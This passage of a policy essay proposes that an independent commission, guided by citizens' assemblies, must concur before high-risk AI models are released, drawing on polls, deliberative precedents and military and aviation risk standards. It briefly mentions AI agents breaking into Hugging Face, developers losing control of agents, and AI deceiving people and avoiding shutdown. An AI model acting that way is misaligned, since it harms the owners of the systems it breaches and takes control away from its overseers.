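| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
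| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The ban would last only until research proved the more powerful systems safe, so it resembles the first half of the superintelligence statement. Voters preferred it to no regulation but preferred mandatory standards to it, both by wide margins. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That question offered no alternative policy, and it concerned only smarter-than-human AI, while the ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems.

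A campaigner for a ban could therefore quote 63% or 82% from this survey, and an opponent could quote 21%. The 21% is the most useful figure for a concurrence rule, because a representative who dislikes a release can usually ask for stronger safeguards instead of choosing between a ban and no restriction. The sample came from opt-in web panels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than NORC's.

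Most voters prefer careful AI development even when rapid development is presented as a way to stay ahead of China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks to the country, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac asked about the two aims separately and found that 81% wanted safety to come before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Many people evidently want both, so pollsters have to make them choose to learn which they would give up.

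Both sides can also choose which consequences to mention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that near-term harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health, raised concern more than warnings of extinction. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), 48% of nearly 52,000 Americans ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, so a developer writing its own concurrence question would have reason to mention cures for diseases such as cancer first.

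### How much risk people would accept

An Australian survey of 933 people asked more directly about the size of the risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the main results:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a 50-year delay had majority support.
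- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The last result also means that about half did not rule out a 1% risk once they had heard about the benefits. That is 300,000 times the risk of death on a flight. A passenger's death and a global catastrophe are not really comparable, but nobody who seriously wanted AI to be as safe as aviation could accept 1%. When people say AI should be as safe as flying, they probably mean that it should be very safe and don't have a number in mind. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) similarly remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

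The survey provides some evidence on the disagreement between Häggström and Bostrom. Häggström expects most people to refuse a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse even for a life of 1,000 years. Half of these Australians refused a similar risk for a much smaller reward, so he could be right, but opinion looks more divided than he suggests. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33%. People who refuse a 1% risk are evidently not just trying to maximise their own life expectancy, so it would be wrong to infer their consent from a calculation that assumes they are.

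The support for delay is harder to interpret. At the current death rate, about 1 in 13 people alive today would die during a 10-year wait, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. Support might fall below 80% if the question included this information.

The 4,000 figure in Noetel's title is less reliable than the survey answers. It comes from comparing about 150 aviation deaths a year with forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 that range from 2% to 12%.

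### What the public expects, and what the staff expect

People's consent to AI risk would count for little if they had a much weaker technology in mind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared what American adults and Anthropic's staff expect of AI. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers expected that of their own jobs.

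The two groups reasoned similarly. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and good information could narrow that disagreement.

Anthropic's employees could be wrong. People who expect great things from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and they gain if investors share their view. But if the employees are right, most Americans who approved of AI development in August 2026 were approving of something much less powerful than what the employees expected to exist by 2030. Anyone asking for the public's agreement should tell people what the developer expects its future models to do, as well as what its current one can do.

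### How deliberation works

Some methods give people information before asking for their views. The simplest is a longer questionnaire. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland, for example, introduced the possible benefits and harms of AI before it asked about options for regulation. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls go much further, usually in four steps:

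1. **Random selection.** Organisers contact thousands of people at random. From those willing to take part, they choose a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. They usually pay participants, so that people with little money or time can come.
2. **Briefing.** Participants receive written material and hear from experts and advocates on each side. Ideally, both sides check the material beforehand.
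3. **Discussion.** They talk in small groups with a moderator, who stops a few confident people from dominating, and agree on questions for the experts.
4. **Decision.** An assembly votes on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, each person fills in the same questionnaire before and after, so organisers can see who changed their mind.

Random selection matters because the people who volunteer for an event on AI risk are unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was about 50%. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. Differences in timing and wording may explain some of that gap, but an open meeting would still be a poor way to find out what the public accepts.

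A randomly selected assembly can favor a release by chance. If an informed public were evenly split, at least 55 members of a 100-person assembly would vote for the release about 18% of the time, and at least 60 would do so only about 3% of the time. An assembly that can approve a serious risk should therefore need more than a bare majority.

### South Korea's reactors

In 2017 South Korea used deliberation to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel them, but construction was well under way. The government suspended the work, appointed a committee to run the process, and said it would respect the result.

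The organisers phoned about 20,000 people and chose 500 to match the population. The participants studied the arguments for about a month and then met for three days. At the start, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them and 36% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% of the 471 who completed the process voted to finish them, and construction resumed.

This is the best precedent for public concurrence with a technological risk, because ordinary people received information and decided on a specific project, and the government followed their decision even though it had wanted the opposite. The process also took only about three months. With 471 people, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the majority was probably not due to chance.

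It represented the people most exposed less well. The reactors are in Ulsan, which has about 2% of the country's population, so a proportional sample would include only about ten of its residents. An assembly on AI should have extra places for groups who face more of the risk, such as patients of hospitals with weak computer security. It should also have extra places for old or seriously ill people, because they lose most from a delay.

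### AI assemblies and the company exercises of 2023

A few exercises of this kind have dealt with AI, but they had much less power. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, gathered 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss the future of AI. They produced recommendations for European policy, but negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to change the main decision.

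Three AI companies ran their own experiments in 2023. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Meta worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in four countries.

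These exercises showed that thousands of people can discuss AI sensibly online, and Anthropic's affected how an actual model was trained. But the companies asked participants how a model should behave, such as how human a chatbot should seem, not whether the company should take the risk of building or releasing it. They also chose the topics and were free to ignore the answers. The published safety frameworks show little sign of asking the public about risk either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for public consultation because there was no evidence that the company had asked people what level of risk they find acceptable.

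A better question for an assembly would be how often an AI system should be allowed to fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, after which standards bodies would turn the rates into technical requirements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals to get similar input from panels of different interest groups. Citizens could set acceptable failure rates every year or two, and engineers could apply them to each new model.

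### Putting it to a vote

Referendums can stop a technology even at a very late stage. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting a nuclear power station that their government had already built at Zwentendorf. The station has never produced nuclear power. In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended several times since. The Swiss moratorium partly supports Bostrom's worry that a temporary pause can become permanent, though elected politicians chose each extension.

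The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let voters decide some laws directly. Companies can spend heavily to influence these votes. In California in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and about 59% of voters approved it. Its opponents, mainly labour unions, had far less money. An AI company facing a vote on its main product would have an even stronger reason to spend.

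An assembly can make a referendum better informed. In 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. This process combined the assembly's careful discussion with a binding vote open to the whole electorate, but it took about 18 months from the assembly's first meetings on the subject.

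### Which methods could count as concurrence

| Method | Are people informed? | Is the result binding? | Fast enough for every release? | Main ways to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Barely | No | Yes | Wording, choice of alternatives, fake respondents |
| Citizens' assembly or deliberative poll | Yes, if developers disclose enough | Only if a government commits to it | No | Choice of question, briefing and experts |
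| Referendum | Unevenly | Often | No | Campaign spending, misleading claims |
| Company exercise | Sometimes | No | Possibly | The company runs it and can ignore it |

Polls are the only public method that is clearly fast enough for releases every few months, but no one is obliged to follow them. In a June poll, voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In late September, President Trump nevertheless announced that the AI industry would police itself through voluntary measures. Claims Journal reports that these include third-party safety assessments. A user representative who could be ignored like this would not meet the fifth condition.

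Polls are also becoming easier to fake. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents. Anyone with a stake in a release could use such agents to answer an opt-in poll. Recruiting respondents at random by post or telephone makes this much harder, but it costs more and takes longer.

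Assemblies inform participants better than polls or votes do, but they depend on what the developer discloses. METR's reviewers saw evidence at Anthropic that the public could not, and 100 randomly chosen citizens are unlikely to get the same access. But they could question the reviewers and learn which subjects the redactions prevent the reviewers from discussing. Assembly members are also harder to lobby than officials, because they serve briefly and nobody knows in advance who they will be.

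None of these methods could give informed approval to each release quickly enough. An assembly could instead set standing conditions, as South Korea's might have done for all future reactors, and leave an official body to apply them. People in other countries would still have no say unless the assembly included some of them. Organisers can recruit internationally, as Meta did, but no government has promised to obey a global assembly.

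### Does the public know enough to judge?

Critics of letting the public decide on AI can point to how little attention most people give the subject. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed it as one of their two most important issues. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll in which AI came last of 13 issues. People who expect extinction but worry more about other issues may not have thought very hard about the risk. Experts and the public also disagree about the benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 84% of experts were positive about AI's effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public.

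The objection is a good reason not to let the public judge the technical evidence, but a weaker reason to exclude people from deciding how much risk is worth taking, because that decision also depends on values. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis while working on nuclear power. Starr thought risk analysis had to account for public attitudes and values. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but has no special expertise in deciding how many cured patients would make that chance acceptable.

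Even on the technical question, a government that defers to experts has to choose which ones to believe, because their estimates differ widely. The AI researchers whose median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was 5% had a mean of 16.2%, which shows that some gave far higher numbers.

It's hard to predict how better information would change people's views. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 72% of those who scored highest on a test about current AI were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But respondents got credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured awareness of the dangers. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually keen, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. In South Korea, information and discussion made people more willing to accept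 the reactors. A developer that is confident in its evidence should therefore have less to fear from an assembly than from an ordinary poll.

Most people do not seem to want to make every decision themselves. The voters in Gold's article thought the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate it. In Labow's survey, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. These answers fit an independent commission, with a regular assembly telling it how cautious to be, better than they fit a vote on every model.

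## Setting the risk level, the disclosures and the rules for refusal

An independent commission would still need a rule for which models it reviews, even if a citizens' assembly told it how cautious to be. A rule that covered every model would fill the commission's time with low-risk chatbots, but if developers decided what to submit, the commission might never review the most dangerous model.

### Adapting the military trigger

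MIL-STD-882E puts any accident that could kill one person in its top severity category. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users will probably contribute to a death every year, for example through bad medical advice. Read literally, the standard would rate almost every release High, and every release would need concurrence.

The matrix also works badly for the largest disasters, because it has no category above Catastrophic. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing all 340 million people in a country, which is an expected 170 deaths a year. That probability counts as Improbable, so the risk is Medium and a program manager could accept it alone.

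A public rule could reserve concurrence for events that might kill or seriously injure many outsiders at once, and leave ordinary product harms to regulators and courts. It would then need extra severity categories for, say, a thousand deaths and a million deaths. The Range Commanders Council already treats large accidents separately. Under its chart of tolerable risks, an accident that causes ten times as many casualties must be less than a tenth as likely. The chart stops at 1,000 casualties, so an AI rule would have to extend it.

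### Who should draw the line

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They distinguish measuring risk, which is technical, from setting risk tolerance, the amount of harm a society is prepared to bear. In their account of Chauncey Starr's work, a technologist in a democracy measures the risk and lets others decide what is acceptable. Starr thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when experts did both.

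Starr proposed an explicit upper bound on the risk from nuclear power, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, which Starr considered similar to the risks of everyday life. The design target was 1 in 100 million. AI companies publish no risk limit this definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework about 4% for setting a risk tolerance because the company promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without saying what that level was.

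Khlaaf and Myers West, writing mainly about military AI in April 2025, dismissed worries about autonomous models as speculative. That dismissal is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Their point about who should set the risk level has become more important, because the company that ran the test also chose how much risk other people would bear.

The usual reply is that setting thresholds takes technical judgment. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Testers can measure capabilities fairly well, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A strict limit on estimated risk would also reward developers for producing low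 estimates.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the latter for decisions. For example:

1. A legislature decides that no release may raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000.
2. Analysts work out what an attacker would need, such as expertise, materials and a way to avoid detection.
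3. They estimate what kind of help from a model would push the chance past the limit. It might be guiding a novice through the hardest laboratory step.
4. Testers check whether the model can give that help.

The first step requires value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues accept this and call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, so they disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West less than one might expect. Congress could set the tolerable risk after hearing from an assembly, and the commission's technical staff could handle the remaining steps.

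The staff would still have a lot of power. An analyst who thinks attackers mainly lack materials will tolerate much more capable models than one who thinks they mainly lack expertise. The commission should therefore publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can, and let developers and outside scientists challenge it.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense first rates software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, without estimating the chance of failure. More critical software then gets more analysis and testing. According to the standard's guidance, insufficient evidence "should be assessed as risk". An AI rule could likewise send a model to the commission because the model can act on its own inside other people's networks, even if nobody can say how likely it is to do harm.

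### Unsettled questions about accepting AI risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review published in February 2026, finds that companies apply capability thresholds inconsistently. Some treat them as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to add safeguards. Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on factors such as how many people want to carry out an attack.

Companies often leave out a safety margin as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards.

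The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Many developers report marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. They may compare the model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The review warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs while every comparison looks reassuring. If each model raises the yearly chance of disaster by 10% over the one before, the chance after ten models is 2.6 times what it was at the start. A concurrence rule should fix the baseline at a particular date and require developers to report total risk.

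Nobody has settled how to add up different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. One should be enough to trigger a review, because the people exposed to a cyberattack may not be the people who gain from safer biology. But if concurrence were required only when a single hazard reached ten expected deaths a year, a model with ten hazards of nine expected deaths each would go unreviewed despite a total of 90. The commission should therefore review a model if any single hazard or the total reaches the threshold.

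### What the representative must see

The Range Commanders Council has a good list of what to show the official who approves a launch. It includes the risk that remains after all precautions, the main assumptions behind the estimate, the size of the uncertainty, and the protective measures the range considered and those it adopted. The official must also see the risk if the system for destroying a stray rocket fails.

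That last item would be especially useful for AI. Suppose a model's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If someone finds a way to switch the filters off, a hundred times as many get through. A representative who sees only the estimate with working filters would not know how much that estimate depends on them.

The representative also needs the developer's records. An AI equivalent of the military hazard log would list every serious incident in testing, including those the developer considers fixed, along with any written objections from its staff. FAA rules (eCFR) require a launch operator's risk estimates to be at least as cautious as the record of past accidents suggests. Under a similar rule, a developer that had lost control of agents several times in a year could not estimate the chance of another loss at one in a million.

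### What the public can see

Some details would help attackers, and others would help competitors build dangerous models sooner. This is a reason to limit what the public sees, but not what its representative sees:

| Subject | The commission sees | The public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Possible disaster | The full scenario | A general description and the number of people at risk |
| Probability | Every estimate and its reasoning | The range, and who gave each estimate |
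| Tests | All results, including failed and abandoned tests | Scores and conclusions, without working methods of attack |
| Weaknesses in other people's software | Everything | The number and type, with details once the owners have fixed them |
| Safeguards | How they work and how testers beat them | Which kinds exist and whether testers beat them |
| Disagreements | Everything | Who disagreed, and about what |

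The commission should decide what to redact, after hearing from the developer. Anthropic currently makes that choice for METR's reviews of Anthropic's models, and may make it fairly, but a company will always judge some embarrassing facts too dangerous to publish. Each redaction should carry a reason and an expiry date. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that in military uses, government classification adds to corporate secrecy. For those uses, the congressional committee that takes the commission's place would have to see the evidence in private and publish at least its vote.

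Giving the commission complete files creates a new target for spies. The commission could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the embedded assessors do, instead of holding copies.

### Presenting a risk that nobody can measure

A single number is a poor way to present a risk on which experts disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the European code accepts scores, matrices and probability distributions, but that nobody has given specific guidance on how to use them to present risk honestly and in a way that is useful for a decision.

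Confidence intervals can also mislead. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion. It does not mean that the true risk probably lies in that range, since the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies.

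An average can also hide disagreement. In the survey of AI researchers quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean estimate was more than three times the median, so a commission that saw only one of the two figures could badly misjudge the researchers' views.

A better presentation would give each estimate separately, with its author and reasons, and show whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a fatal disaster at 1 in 5,000 and outside assessors put it at 1 in 200. The risk is Serious on the first estimate and High on the second, so concurrence is required either way. If the developer's figure were 1 in 2 million, the risk would be Medium on that estimate, and whether anyone outside the company had a say would depend on which estimate was used. The rule should then use the highest estimate supported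 by serious evidence.

The commission can also ask how likely the disaster would have to be before it refused. If a model is expected to save 30 lives a year and its worst accident would kill 10,000 people, the expected gains and losses are equal at a yearly probability of 0.3%. The members then need to judge only whether the evidence puts the risk clearly below 0.3%, which is easier than agreeing on a specific probability. People who think one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than 10,000 separate deaths would choose a lower threshold.

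### Deadlines and silence

The commission should have a deadline, because otherwise it could block a model without giving a reason, simply by never answering. Thirty days seems reasonable for a release, with one 30-day extension if the commission explains what it still needs to know. The 30 days should start only when the file is complete, because otherwise a developer could send the important test results on day 29.

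Silence should not count as agreement to a release. The Air Force treats silence as permission to keep a fleet flying for a few days, but those aircraft are already in service, and a new model is not. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. The looser rule applies to trials, which are small and which the agency can stop.

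An AI rule could make the same distinction. The commission's silence might count as approval for a contained test that closely resembles one it has already approved, but it should never do so for a release, especially one that publishes the model's weights. If the commission misses its deadline for deciding on a release, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision within days, though the court should not make the decision itself.

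A risk discovered after release needs a different default, because hospitals may rely on the model by then and switching it off at once could hurt patients. It makes sense to keep the model running for a short interim period, as long as the commission can end that period at any time and the developer tells users about the problem on the first day.

### What the developer may do after a refusal

A refusal should come with written reasons and, where possible, a description of what would change the answer. The developer could then:

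- reduce the risk and apply again
- propose a narrower release, for example to vetted security teams
- bring new evidence that the estimate was too high
- appeal to a court on the ground that the commission broke its own rules

A developer that is refused concurrence should not be able to use the model freely inside the company instead. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know very little about how they decide to do so. Each refusal should therefore state which activities it covers. A refusal could otherwise stop research that might make the model safe, so contained safety research should continue under the concurrence that already covers the developer's tests.

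### Who may override a refusal

Military practice leaves room for emergencies, since range commanders can exceed the launch limits through a documented waiver.

An AI rule needs something similar, because a model that the commission has refused could turn out to be the best defence against an epidemic or attack already under way. The president is the obvious person to decide, because the president is elected and does not work for the developer. The president should have to sign the override personally before anyone is exposed, and the record should include the estimated number of deaths, the reason for accepting them and the date the override ends. Congress should get the full record immediately, and the public should get a redacted version.

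This would require each override to name the person responsible and include a published estimate of the harm, though a president could still override every refusal. Currently, a president who favours the AI industry can allow a model's release without publishing any such estimate. Congress could make overrides harder by limiting each one to 90 days unless it voted for an extension.

### The rival who will deploy anyway

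Developers often object that refusing one model achieves nothing if a rival not bound by the rule releases a similar one. A law can cover every developer within one country, so the objection applies to foreign companies and governments.

If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, how much harm a refusal prevents depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a model gives attackers a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths a year, and a foreign rival will release an equally dangerous model in three months. Attackers need only one such model, so a refusal prevents only three months of risk, or about 25 expected deaths. That is still worth a good deal, but far less than the refusal seemed to prevent before counting the rival's model.

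Accidents are different, because each model can cause one independently. If each model has a 1% yearly chance of escaping control and killing 10,000 people, releasing the second one roughly doubles the risk, so the rival's recklessness doesn't excuse releasing it.

Competition also makes developers less careful. A company that hurries because it fears its rivals gives them a reason to hurry too. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating.

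In reply, Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and developed risk analysis during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, did not treat the race as a reason to drop limits on public risk. They also argue that a military that adopts unreliable AI to keep ahead of China may give China more weaknesses to exploit. This argument is persuasive for systems that break easily, but it does not address a rival whose model is both dangerous and effective. They were also too quick to assume that AI would not be a decisive advantage.

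A representative should therefore listen to the argument from competition but ask for evidence. The developer would have to say which rival it means, when that rival is likely to release its model, and how a domestic release would make anybody safer. A domestic release sometimes would help, because hospitals and banks could use the model to find their own weaknesses first. That benefit supports giving defenders early access, but it rarely supports releasing the model to everybody.

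### One release, step by step

Suppose a company wants to release a model in a country of 340 million people. Its assessors think the model could help a small group spread a disease, and they estimate a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 a year. Averaged over the population, each person's chance of dying in such an outbreak is about 3 in 10 million a year.

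In the MIL-STD-882E risk matrix, the severity is Catastrophic. A probability of 1% is at the bottom of the Probable band in the standard's example levels, so the risk is High. A slightly lower estimate would fall in the Occasional band, where a Catastrophic severity still makes the risk High.

The risk level depends on the unit of time used to measure probability. The Department of Defense lets programs measure it over the life of an item, a year of service or some other exposure. A 1% chance per year is about 1 in 37,000 per day, which would be Remote, and about 1 in 50 million per minute, which would be Improbable. A company that could choose the unit could turn a High risk into a Medium one and avoid concurrence. The commission has to fix the unit in advance, and this example uses a year.

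**Comparing it with a rocket launch.** The FAA's public limits, 1 in a million for one person and 0.0001 expected casualties in total, count serious injuries as well as deaths and apply to one launch, while the figures for the model count deaths over a year. The Range Commanders Council also has an advisory yearly limit of 0.001 expected deaths among the public, which is a closer match. The table includes a second version of the model that is 100 times less likely to cause the outbreak:

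| | 1% a year | 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 1 |
| One person's chance of death in a year | About 3 in 10 million | About 3 in a billion |
| Probability level and risk level | Probable, High | Remote, Serious |
| FAA individual limit, per launch | Within it | Within it |
| FAA collective limit, per launch | 1,000,000 times over | 10,000 times over |
| Test ranges' collective limit on deaths, per year | 100,000 times over | 1,000 times over |

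Both versions exceed the collective limit but not the individual one. The individual risk looks tiny because it is spread across 340 million people. If the same outbreak threatened a country of 3.4 million, the number of deaths would be the same, but each person's risk would be about 3 in 100,000, far above the individual limit. A trigger for AI should therefore apply when a risk exceeds either limit.

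The first version only narrowly passes the individual test. If the outbreak also seriously injured more than about 24,000 people, each person's chance of becoming a casualty would exceed 1 in a million. The test ranges also have an advisory limit of 1 in 10 million on one person's chance of death per mission. A year of exposure to the model carries about three times that risk.

The release fails the collective test by a factor of 100,000, which means the company is asking the public to bear far more risk than any launch operator may. Somebody should have to agree to that on the public's behalf. Failing the test does not prove that the release is wrong. Road traffic kills roughly 40,000 Americans a year, and few people want to ban it. Launch limits are so strict partly because people under a flight path get little from any one rocket.

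In the first application, the risk is High, so the chief executive has to accept it and the full commission has to concur first. Suppose the commission has seven members and needs five votes to concur. It sees the whole scenario, the tests with safeguards off, the estimate for the case where the filters fail, and the dispute over the size of the risk. The company puts the risk at 0.2% and the assessors put it at 1%, but both figures are High, so the dispute does not affect the procedure. The public gets a summary with both figures, which describes the danger as a deliberate outbreak and leaves out the laboratory details.

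The company expects the model to save 30 lives a year through better diagnosis. By the company's own risk estimate, the model would also cause 20 expected deaths a year, for a net saving of 10 lives. By the assessors' estimate, it would cause 100 expected deaths a year. The commission refuses because the evidence does not show that the risk is clearly below the break-even figure of 0.3%. It says it would reconsider if access to the model's biological abilities were limited to vetted laboratories.

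The company cannot release the model or use it for ordinary work, but it can continue contained safety research. If it asks the president for an override, the president has to sign a statement accepting about 100 expected deaths a year in return for about 30 lives saved.

In its second application, the company adds vetting that it says keeps out 90% of would-be attackers, and a new filter that stops 90% of the rest. Together they would cut the risk by a factor of 100, to 0.01% a year. This lowers the risk level to Serious, so a less senior executive can accept it if a panel of three commissioners concurs.

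The panel cannot confirm the new figure by observing the model, because it would take about 30,000 years without an outbreak to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.01%. The members therefore have to examine the safeguards, especially whether they fail independently. An attacker clever enough to pass the vetting may also be good at beating the filter. If half of those who pass the vetting can also beat the filter, the risk falls by a factor of only 20, to 0.05%, and expected deaths are 5 a year.

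That is still Serious, and well below the 30 lives the model should save. The panel concurs for one year, provided the company keeps the weights private, reports every successful attempt to bypass the filter, and applies again before it weakens the vetting or makes the model markedly more capable. The panel also adds the 5 expected deaths to its running total for all the models on the market.

The panel could reasonably have refused if that total were already too high, or if the 30 lives saved were all those of paying customers while the outbreak would threaten everyone. The company could then ask the full commission to review the decision within 30 days. It could not release the model until the commission concurred or the president signed an override.
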